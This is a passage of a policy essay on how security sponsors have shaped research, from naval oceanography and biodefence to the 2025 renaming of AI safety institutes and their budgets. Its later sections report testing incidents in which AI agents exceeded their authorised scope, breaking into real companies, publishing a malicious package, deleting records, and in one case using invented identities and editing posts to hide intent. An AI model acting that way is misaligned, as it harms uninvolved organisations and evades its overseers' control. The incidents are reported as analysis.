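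The squid is a rather weak example, because without the Navy there would have been no Alvin to search for it. Climate research is a more serious example. Drawing on archival research, Oreskes argues that American oceanographers could have made climate change a central topic at any time in the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s, and that the Navy's priorities kept early proposals from advancing. Oceanographers also neglected marine life, including the effects of the Navy's own equipment on it.

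A reader can accept these examples without assuming a "true" oceanography, as long as people wanted to do the work, the sponsor had other priorities and there was too little money elsewhere. Jouvenet finds Oreskes's case convincing but is slightly uneasy that she draws such broad conclusions from three research centres, and he suggests a comparison with other countries. This would be a good test. Her argument would be much stronger if oceanographers with less naval money took up climate research sooner, but if they ignored it too, the Navy was probably not the main cause.

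Weisel tested this another way, by following plasma physics, the study of hot, electrically charged gases, as its main sponsor's interest rose and fell. Money for fusion power research supported much of the field in the 1950s. Fusion research met technical setbacks and slow funding in the 1960s, then flourished again in the 1970s. Weisel found that fusion money often led to results that plasma physicists considered basic, which supports Geiger. But the 1970s revival also narrowed the field and weakened work on plasmas in space and industry.

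By then the main goal was to generate electricity. This civilian goal had much the same effect that Forman blamed on the military, so some of what he found may happen whenever a single sponsor with a practical goal pays for most of a field's research.

### The cost of secrecy

Secrecy is a more distinctive effect of security sponsors, and easier to date. The Atomic Energy Commission classified magnetic fusion research from 1951 to 1958, partly because a working reactor could have made material for bombs. At secret meetings in 1955, theorists at Princeton presented a general method for testing whether a plasma would stay confined, but they could not publish it until 1958. In 1957 Clifford Furnas, chancellor of the University of Buffalo, told a congressional committee that the government should hardly ever classify basic science. He said openness "helps us more than it helps them", and Representative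 Clare Hoffman asked whether he meant that Americans knew less than the Russians.

Oceanographers may have lost more. In the 1950s and 1960s they mapped the seabed with the Navy's help but could not share the details. The maps contained evidence for plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of slowly moving plates. Oreskes argues that secrecy delayed the theory's acceptance. Geologists were better placed to interpret the data but did not have it. Some oceanographers got round the rules by publishing the maps at a coarser resolution.

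Sponsors could impose secrecy even on work they had not chosen. The highways largely avoided it because civilian officials ran the programme and roads for public use could hardly be kept secret.

### The Mansfield Amendment

Around 1950 the armed services often paid for research with no clear military purpose. Wolfe, in *Defending Cold War Science*, cites estimates that the Office of Naval Research alone supplied more than three-quarters of federal research money in the late 1940s and early 1950s. She agrees with Forman that most military funding came with conditions, even when sponsors didn't closely supervise the work. Still, according to Physics Today, half of that office's research money went to non-military work, mostly at universities, so a physicist could take defence money and largely ignore defence.

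Congress tried to end this arrangement in 1969. Section 203 of the defence authorization for fiscal 1970 barred the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation" (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 91-121*, 1969). The section is usually called the Mansfield Amendment, after Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield. Physics Today reported in February 1970 that many scientists welcomed the prospect of less military influence on campus. Others worried that if they told the Pentagon their work was useful for war, they would have to explain that to protesting students who had heard them call it pure.

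Mansfield asked Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office to check how the Defense Department had applied the rule. Their report, *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship of Research*, found that the services had rejected 434 of about 6,600 projects. Of those, 220 were due to receive a total of $8.8 million in fiscal 1970, about 2 percent of the $379 million for research. The long-term loss was larger, because the services funded projects in instalments. In the Air Force, 72 rejected projects that cost $3.9 million in 1970 had already received nearly $19 million.

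Some of the rejected work was plainly civilian. For 14 years the Navy had paid for research on preventing tooth decay, but it decided that most sailors did not serve long enough for the research to matter. The Air Force rejected a study of violent social protest, which it thought suited the State Department better. Less predictably, it also rejected research on collisions between birds and aircraft.

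Physics also lost defence funding. The Air Force decided to cancel 26 nuclear physics projects costing $12 million, saying they belonged with the Atomic Energy Commission or NASA, and the Navy decided to stop funding fundamental and particle physics.

The Pentagon had not told anyone how to apply the test. An official in its research office told the auditors that he thought there should be no specific criteria, so reviewers used their own judgment and often contradicted each other:

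- Navy reviewers first rejected 5 of 200 projects in general physics. Their superiors raised the number to 47.
- Army field offices rejected 28 projects with fiscal 1970 money, and headquarters reinstated half of them.
- The Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's office for longer-term research, rejected nothing, including a $9.6 million project on computer tools for the behavioural sciences that GAO thought questionable.

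The low rejection rate cannot show whether the military directed the research or someone merely described it as military. It could support Forman, because if only one project in fifteen lacked a direct military use, the services had got what they paid for. But officials who wanted to keep good research also had a reason to find a military use for it, and the reversals show that the wording left them a lot of room to do so.

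The rule did not last. Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970) reported that the House voted in May 1970 to drop it for the next fiscal year, after its Armed Services Committee called the rule "fraught with danger". Meanwhile, the Defense Department was going further than the law required by stopping some projects that used money left over from earlier years. Congress later settled on a looser standard, and the permanent code, as reproduced in Justia's *2016 US Code* (2016), requires only a "potential relationship" to a military function, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense.

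The amendment shows people who depend on defence money that Congress can change the terms. The services had been content to fund research on particle physics and tooth decay, but Congress insisted on a military purpose. Nearly fifty years later, congressional critics of the Pentagon's medical research wanted a similar restriction. The government tried to soften the effects of the 1969 rule by asking Congress for more money for the National Science Foundation so that the foundation could take over some of the best projects, which GAO thought desirable. Researchers whose projects did not move lost their funding because of a test introduced after they had begun.

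Losing the national security justification could damage a field as much as losing its defence budget. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas. Kevles (1995) connected its loss of support to the end of the Cold War, when physicists could no longer present high-energy physics as a contribution to national security. The project's rising cost would have been a problem in any decade, but physicists had also lost an argument they were used to making.

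### Biodefence and the letter of 2005

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news organizations and senators, and five people died. Congress responded with a large increase in biodefence research, which aims to protect people against germs used as weapons. Most of the research money went through the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal sponsor of medical research. Its institute for infectious diseases received about $1.5 billion for biodefence in fiscal 2003. The justification was defence, but a civilian health agency chose the projects and paid for them.

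In March 2005 more than 700 microbiologists published an open letter in *Science* to the NIH director, Elias Zerhouni. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University organized it. The signatories argued that biodefence had pulled money and people away from germs that mattered more to public health, and called this "a misdirection of NIH priorities". They compared the number of grants before and after 2001:

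| Subject of the grants | 1996 to 2000 | 2001 to January 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six diseases linked to bioweapons, including anthrax and plague | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | 27 percent fewer |
| Model microbes, used to study basic biology | 490 | 289 | 41 percent fewer |

The comparison overstates the decline, because the first period lasted five years and the second a little over four. Per year, grants for other disease-causing microbes fell from about 125 to 112, or by 11 percent, and grants for model microbes fell from about 98 to 71, or by 28 percent. The 28 percent drop is still large, especially since Congress had doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003. Microbiologists who did not work on bioweapons might reasonably have expected more grants in those years.

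Zerhouni and Anthony Fauci, who ran the infectious disease institute, replied that Congress had added the biodefence money because of the attacks and would not otherwise have given it to other parts of microbiology. Fauci also expected the research to help against ordinary infections, since work on vaccines and the immune system usually applies to more than one germ.

Both sides could be right, because new money can enlarge a field while some of the work in it shrinks. Ignoring any overlap, the total of the table's three rows rose from 1,150 grants to 1,243, even though the second period was shorter. The security money made the field as a whole larger, as Zerhouni and Fauci maintained. But grants outside biodefence fell from 1,117 to 746, which was the signatories' complaint.

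The shift in grants could have happened in several ways. Microbiologists may have left their old subjects because anthrax was easier to fund. They may also have continued much the same research and mentioned anthrax in their applications, as oceanographers supposedly presented their projects as useful to the Navy. In that case, grant counts would have shifted greatly while laboratory work barely changed. Or the NIH may have rejected more applications for ordinary microbiology, which would be the most direct form of displacement.

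Counts of applications could show whether researchers left work on ordinary bacteria by choice or were turned away by the NIH, which counts of awards cannot. If researchers sent in fewer applications and the success rate held steady, they were leaving by choice. If they sent in as many as before and the success rate fell, the NIH was turning them away. Following the same people before and after 2001 would show how many changed subject, and reading their papers would show how many had only described their work differently. The signatories' figures show that awards shifted, but it is hard to say how much the research itself changed.

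The effect of defence money on a field's other work also depends on the supply of researchers. Physics had time to train more people. Kaiser shows that the number of physics doctorates after the war grew twice as fast as the number in all fields combined, and that the number of departments offering them doubled between 1958 and 1960. Some of those students might otherwise have become chemists or engineers, but physics did not have to staff its military projects entirely from its existing laboratories. (Physics also shrank faster than the other fields when the boom ended.) The biodefence budget, by contrast, grew enormously in about two years, less time than it takes to train a microbiologist, so in the short run most of the people it paid for had to come from other work. The same would be true of AI safety if a security agency offered money faster than the field could train people.

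The best later evidence on publications comes from *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (Dias and colleagues, 2010). It compared papers on anthrax and Ebola, two of the germs the new laws regulated most strictly, with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium. After 2002, more papers on anthrax and Ebola were published, by more authors, and new authors entered the field faster. But authors also left the field faster than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*.

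Researchers also published fewer papers on anthrax and Ebola for each million dollars of American funding, between a half and a fifth as many as before. New security rules, the cost of building secure laboratories and the difficulty of spending so much so quickly may explain part of this. The study suggests that many of the new authors did not stay, but it does not show what they had worked on before, so it cannot settle whether the letter's signatories were right about displacement.

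## Whether a security label has brought AI safety money and standing

Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025, which provided something close to a test of the security label. In February Britain's became the AI Security Institute. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has neither "safety" nor "security" in its name. Both bodies test advanced AI models, and both belong to civilian departments. If the word "security" attracts money, the British institute should have gained more from its new name than the American one. It did gain more, but only 20 months later, and the events of those months explain the money better than the name does.

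### The reasons the two governments gave

Peter Kyle, then Britain's Technology Secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", and gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

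Kyle's second reason was to keep the institute out of arguments about speech. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said its staff were scientists who "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". Ten days later, in his *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), he told the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was handling bias through other programmes.

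He also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Kyle still listed the loss of human control over AI among the subjects its staff worked on.

The American Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave almost the opposite reason. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Yet most of the tasks he gave CAISI were security tasks, so it had a defence justification even though it wasn't labelled as a defence body. It was to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, look for hidden "backdoors" in adversaries' systems, and work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

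Both governments wanted to drop the word "safety". The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) pointed out that, for some people, "AI safety" had come to include emotional harm, a highly partisan subject. Dropping the word may have helped advocates regardless of what replaced it. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, interpreted the American name change as a continuation of the institute's core mission and a sign of support from both parties. An administration that disliked the old institute could have closed it instead. If the new name helped to save it, advocates gained from the removal of "safety", since the name "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" doesn't include "security".

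### What happened to the budgets

The British figures below come from DSIT (2025), the science department that houses the institute, and from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* gives the American appropriation for fiscal 2026, and Roll Call reports the authorization that a House committee approved. The amounts for 2024 and 2025 come from a company blog post, Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, so they are less certain.

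| Period | Name | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2025/26 | AI Security Institute | £66 million | Department's budget |
| Britain, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | AI Security Institute | £60 million a year | Department's plan |
| Britain, October 2026 | AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Announced before the Budget |
| US, fiscal 2024 and 2025 | AI Safety Institute until June 2025 | $10 million a year | Appropriated |
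| US, fiscal 2026 | CAISI | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
| US, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Center for AI Security and Innovation (proposed) | $20 million a year | Authorization, approved in committee only |

Britain's 2025/26 financial year began six weeks after the renaming, so ministers had probably settled most of the £66 million while the institute still had its old name. The first budget they clearly set under the new name was lower, at £60 million a year for four years, which DSIT said was meant "to maintain current operations". At 2 percent inflation, a flat £60 million would buy about 6 percent less in the fourth year than in the first.

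Other parts of the department's research budget did better. The plan more than doubles the money for ARIA, an agency for high-risk research, from £184 million to £400 million. Of the nine organisations and programmes that DSIT lists, only the institute and Britain's contribution to European Union programmes were due to receive less in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. These figures are no evidence that ministers favoured the institute because of its new name, though it might have done worse under the old one.

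The money came through the June 2025 Spending Review, as part of £2 billion for a plan to expand the use of AI across the economy, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. So it did not come from a security budget either.

The American budget is easier to interpret because it hardly changed. In January 2026 Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that contains CAISI, at least $55 million for AI work, including up to $10 million for CAISI. That matched the reported amounts for the previous two years. IFP, a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, perhaps because it counts other NIST money, and considers even that too little. Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, presented the bill's AI investments as a way to strengthen national security, but Congress did not raise CAISI's share.

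The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the centre a security label, establishing it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would also authorize $20 million a year, twice the 2026 appropriation. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" for the centre's many responsibilities. He proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He based his case on the centre's workload, which would have been the same under any name. By November the administration had renamed the centre again, adding "Super Intelligence" to the title.

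In April 2026, members of the House asked for full funding of NIST's AI work in a letter that opened with an appeal to "responsible innovation" (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole and lists no separate amount for the centre. Congress had not settled the year's funding by early December, and the stopgap that kept agencies running was due to expire on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

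Staff numbers are harder to compare than budgets. Kyle told the Munich conference that Britain had built the world's largest government team for understanding AI's capabilities and risks, so it had done this under the old name. In the United States, Obernolte's bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He proposed an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew that one too.

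### Why Britain found another £120 million

The extra £120 million of October 2026 is the best evidence that the security label has brought money to AI safety. It equals half of the institute's previously promised four-year budget of £240 million. If the institute spent it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its yearly budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the sum to $161 million, which is more than the $120 million that the House bill would authorize for the American centre over six years.

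But the institute had the same name when ministers held its budget flat in 2025, just as Fallon's highway bill used the same name for the roads when it failed and when it passed, so something else must have changed. It may have been the government, since a new chancellor, John Healey, had taken charge of the Budget, or it may have been the technology. Hürriyet Daily News reported that worries had grown in the preceding months after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, which put governments under pressure to act.

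The Treasury did present the money as protection against "hostile threats". Its "AI Security" package came to £415 million:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including a new laboratory
- £120 million for the institute
- £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield"

The institute's share was 29 percent. Its name may have made it easier to include in a package of this kind, although an AI Safety Institute that tested models for the same dangers would also have fit. The security justification probably mattered more than the name, and the incidents gave ministers more reason to believe it.

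The American experience complicates this explanation. In one of the incidents, OpenAI lost control of a model, which then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI disclosed this, Obernolte told FedScoop in July 2026 that the disclosure "just underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", but five months later CAISI had no new appropriation. The difference from Britain is more likely to reflect the two systems of government than any help from the label. A chancellor with a majority in Parliament can add £120 million in one Budget, while Obernolte needs both chambers to pass an authorization and then an appropriation. If Congress gives CAISI a large increase for 2027 without adopting the security name, the case for the label will look weaker still.

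### Access to models and to secrets

A testing body may care about access more than money, because without the company's help it can study a model only after release. The British AI Security Institute tests leading systems before release, and it was already doing so before it was renamed. In the speech announcing the new name, Kyle reported that users could get round the safeguards of every model the institute had tested.

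CAISI gained extensive access without "security" in its name. In May 2026 it signed agreements with three companies (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Executive Gov reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. This matters because testers can learn little about a model's knowledge of nerve agents if it refuses every question about them, and someone who steals the model may be able to remove the refusals. The agreements also allowed testing in classified environments.

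NIST called this work "national security testing", so the justification may well have helped win the companies' trust, though the label was evidently not required.

A risk of relying on that justification appeared the next month. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that called for a classified process to measure what AI models can do in cyberattacks and use the results to decide which count as "covered frontier models". The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge of the process rather than NIST, though they had to consult it. Developers could volunteer their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before wider release, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier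 Models* (2026).

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI as national security concerns grew. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, cited the report in the *CAISI Letter* (2026), which asked the centre to resume publishing its research. Senator Budd's office (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had already published useful work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

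When officials came to see AI as a security matter in June 2026, they turned to the security agencies. The civilian testers had the relevant experience and the companies' trust, but they seem to have lost influence, at least for a time. Advocates of the security label tend to assume that such a shift will instead raise the standing of the people who already work on AI safety.

In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described a continuing struggle for control inside the White House, with CAISI still expected to play a "crucial" role in voluntary standards for AI models. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned that month after three months in office, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Transformer argued that writing the centre into law would protect it from a hostile administration and help it attract staff.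 A permanent legal basis would probably help CAISI more than any particular word in its name.

### Support from both parties

Obernolte's bill, which had "Security" in the centre's proposed name, left committee on a unanimous vote. This is weak evidence that the label helped, because members of both parties also supported modest AI bills without "security" in their names. On the same day, the committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to give researchers and students access to computing power. It also unanimously approved most of the other AI bills, including ones on training people to build trustworthy AI and tracking flaws in AI systems. Only two bills drew opposition, one on AI lessons in schools and the other on energy and water use in data centres, and each received a single vote against.

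CAISI also had broad support before any such name became law. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, asked Congress to authorize the centre and increase its funding.

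To show that the centre's work was urgent, Obernolte, a Republican, pointed to a company losing control of its own model, which is the central worry of AI safety. He made the point without citing a foreign enemy, although the hacking surely helped.

Kyle claimed that the name "Security" matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, but he cited no survey. A survey experiment could test whether the name affects public support. Researchers would describe the same £60 million testing programme to everyone, but tell one randomly chosen group that an AI Safety Institute runs it and another that an AI Security Institute does. Any difference in support between the two groups would be the effect of the label. Researchers could tell a third group that the programme guards against hostile states, to measure the effect of that justification separately. Even a clear result would not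 show whether legislators respond as the public does, or whether the effect would last once people had heard opponents' arguments.

### The case for a national security agenda

The Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* makes the most developed case for treating advanced AI as a defence problem. It argues that, besides checking the safety of private products, the US government must use the most advanced AI to find out what the country's most dangerous enemies could do with the technology, and prepare to counter it. It also proposes a partnership with AI companies on at least ten major issues, and cooperation with allies, other countries that produce AI and the wider group of countries worried about the risks.

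The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The Hoover proposal says governments need their own capacity to evaluate the dangers of such models before release. A company can test its own model, but it has little reason to test a rival's and no intelligence on how a hostile state plans to use it. Only a government can combine test results with that intelligence.

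AI safety could benefit from this. Suppose a government hires 100 people to test whether models can help design a pathogen, and gives them powerful computers and access to unreleased systems. The same people could use much of the same equipment to test whether a model deceives its supervisors. IFP makes a related case for "readiness", meaning the government's ability to anticipate developments in AI instead of being surprised by them. Those surprises would include a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend.

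Still, the Hoover proposal is for actual defence work rather than safety work labelled as defence. People who mainly want research on misalignment would have to trust that the testers had time left for it and that their managers would let them do it.

### Leicht's doubts, and what happened next

Leicht argued in early 2025 that politicians were much slower to treat AI as a security matter than its advocates assumed. He uses "securitisation" broadly, in a sense close to defence control, for any shift of decisions about AI from civilian and commercial circles to national security ones.

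His first reason was that private investors were already paying for AI, and competition between companies was producing rapid progress. The American government had to pay for the atomic bomb because nobody else would have built one. A government takeover of AI might frighten off the investors. He also thought the military value of current models was small compared with their economic value.

His second reason was political. Taking control of AI would be expensive and intrusive, and the technology investors in Trump's coalition wanted the government to spend less and keep out. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he could easily have called it a military victory, but he talked mostly about civilian risks and benefits.

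Leicht thought the security agencies were widely expected to take over because many people had reasons to say they would. Established AI companies could use close ties with the government to keep out newer rivals, and defence contractors could sell more. Safety advocates needed a message for Republicans, who were reluctant to regulate a commercial product but might agree to make a strategic weapon more reliable. Others then adjusted their plans to fit the prediction, which made it more likely to come true. Leicht joked about rushing to rename the safety institute, which Britain had done a few weeks earlier.

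Leicht was right about the months that followed. Lutnick dismissed national security as a pretext for regulation, and Congress kept CAISI's budget at $10 million. The executive order of June 2026 is harder to reconcile with his view, because it gave the NSA a classified role in assessing commercial models only about 15 months after he had thought their military value marginal.

Leicht allowed that an external shock could overcome the barriers. Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, seems to have been a shock of this kind. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told CPO Magazine that Mythos had sped up the administration's return to checking models before release. He added that the order "expands the national-security audience, not the legal authority", since testing remained voluntary. The voluntary testing is consistent with Leicht's argument,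 since the administration took AI more seriously as a security matter but was still unwilling to compel companies.

If this reading is correct, the prophecy was not self-fulfilling. Officials acted because of what a model could do, after more than a year in which talk of security had changed rather little. The sequence of events does not rule out that this talk prepared them to react quickly when Mythos arrived.

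So far, Leicht has been more accurate about the consequences than about the timing. Once capabilities are secret, he wrote, the government can dismiss outside experts by saying they have not seen the real evidence. It can also put decisions about risk beyond public scrutiny, and such arrangements are hard to undo. Within a month of the order, Budd was asking for published research. CAISI had a senator willing to complain, but a new and less popular programme might not.

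### A threat that nobody had to label

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

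On 2 December the NSA had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The Record reported that month that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The NSA's timing strongly suggests that it was reacting to the companies' findings.

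The agencies responded this way without anyone renaming an institute, because they could check the mathematics themselves and protecting government communications was already their job. By comparison, the British institute waited 20 months after its renaming for a substantial increase, which came after models had caused real incidents. Sputnik did more for the 1958 education bill than the word "Defense" in its title did, probably for similar reasons.

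The comparison slightly overstates how much demonstrated threats achieve. The NSA advised replacing old encryption, which network operators will have to do, and such advice is quicker to give than funding. The advice also put no money into research on misalignment. The weaknesses are dangerous because a hostile state or a criminal might exploit them, so agencies can respond by protecting networks without asking whether the models that found the weaknesses are under control.

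Evidence of misalignment is usually harder to act on. If a model deceives its supervisors in a laboratory test, experts may disagree about whether it would do so in ordinary use, and no agency has an obvious duty to respond. The OpenAI incident came closer to evidence an agency could act on, because the model broke into a real company's systems. Advocates who want security agencies to take misalignment seriously will probably need more evidence like this, which agencies can verify and which shows a threat to something they already have to protect.

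## What a security remit includes and leaves out

The military did little to distort the highway programme's priorities, because it had so little control over them. Security backing might do more harm to AI safety. When Britain renamed its institute, the institute dropped bias from its remit, added crime, and went on to publish much more about misalignment than before. Critics had expected it to pursue criminals and hostile states and to neglect AI systems that go wrong without an enemy's involvement. The American remit narrowed more than the British one. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic is more worrying than either change of remit, because it shows what a military customer may do to a supplier that insists on limits.

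### Where safety ends and security begins

Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm to people, institutions or the environment, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. AI security is its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A security problem therefore requires something worth protecting, an adversary, and a weakness the adversary can exploit.

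An earlier framework, *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), focuses more on what each field protects. Safety work deals with the bad consequences of AI failures, and security work protects particular parts or properties of a system. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, can be a failure of security while barely affecting safety. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to pick a simple lock does little harm, because library books also explain it, but the user has still defeated a protection.

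Safety and security failures can also cause each other. A hacker who takes over a self-driving car can crash it. A model that follows any instruction it reads has a safety flaw that attackers can exploit by hiding instructions in a web page. Sometimes the remedies conflict. Lin and colleagues point out that openness about how a model works helps engineers find faults but can also show attackers its weaknesses.

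These definitions work well for messages and cars, but less well for a criminal who uses a model to break into a company's network. If the criminal has to jailbreak the model first, this is plainly a security case. But if the criminal downloads a model without safeguards and asks for help, nobody has attacked the AI system, and it has done what its user wanted. Read strictly, neither definition covers this, because the harm was intended and the target was someone else's network. Lin and colleagues still class deliberate misuse as security elsewhere in their paper, and governments do the same. AI security therefore has to cover hostile uses of AI as well as attacks on it.

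Bias is easier to classify. If a model ranks loan applicants unfairly because of patterns in its training data, Lin and colleagues would call that a safety failure, since nobody intended it. It becomes a security failure if someone poisoned the data on purpose. The rejected applicant suffers equally, but an institute that looked only for adversaries would investigate the poisoned data and ignore unintended bias, which is probably far more common.

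### The tests that reached real systems

The 2026 testing incidents are the hardest to classify as inside or outside a security remit. Anthropic (2026) examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

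- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realized that they were real.
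- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July Anthropic described the first three as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers reran the Mythos 5 transcript from chosen points and edited the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had shown "recklessness" and "biased reasoning", meaning that they read evidence in whatever way justified continuing. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent.

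These were safety failures by the test of intent, since no person wanted to harm those companies. For the companies, they were also security breaches by any ordinary standard, because an intruder had used stolen credentials or deleted records. It also matters that the testers had told the models to attack something. They were like a firm that hires a burglar to test its locks and then learns that he has also broken in next door. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide evidence.

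Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed an incident of its own in its *Incident Report* (2026). In this case the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to see the most that the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

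In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Some of the agents had faulty instructions that made it seem that no permitted solution existed, but others behaved this way with correct instructions.

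The institute was testing for misuse and found something closer to misalignment. Its staff concluded that harm may come from capable agents that "take unintended action beyond their authorised scope", as well as from people who misuse models. They could investigate the incident as both a security breach and an alignment failure because the institute employed people who worked on each. If Britain had given security to one body and safety to another, each might have left the incident to the other.

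### What Britain dropped and what it added

The UK AI Safety Institute's remit was broad at the start. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and listed four subjects for early tests: capabilities useful to attackers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. Effects on society included biased outputs and "systemic discrimination", and possible research projects included ways to look for bias in training data. The paper also stated that "both AI safety and security are in scope".

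The UK government announced in February 2025 that the renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle went further and told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" (statement repeated in the Lords as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which included plans for tests of bias.

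However, the work on bias that ministers dropped may have been mostly planned rather than under way. The titles and summaries of the 2024 posts listed on the AI Security Institute's website cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, AI agents and safeguards, but none mentions bias. Staff may have worked on it without publishing a post.

The remits compare as follows. The American column uses the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement of June 2025.

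| Subject | Britain, 2023 | Britain, from 2025 | United States, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Planned for early tests | Left to other programmes | Not mentioned |
| Crime | Cybercrime | Fraud and child sexual abuse added | Not mentioned, apart from cybersecurity |
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included | Main focus of testing |
| Loss of control | Included | Included | Not mentioned |
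| Foreign AI systems | Not singled out | Tests of models from any country | Separate tasks on adversaries' systems |

Kyle's department kept the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI, and its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that systems are fit to use. But the institute was the body with access to leading models before release. Unless those programmes gain similar access, the government may be unable to check an unreleased model for bias. A critic quoted by UKAuthority objected that ministers had "explicitly cut out" bias, and worried that they had no plan for a range of harms they had promised to tackle.

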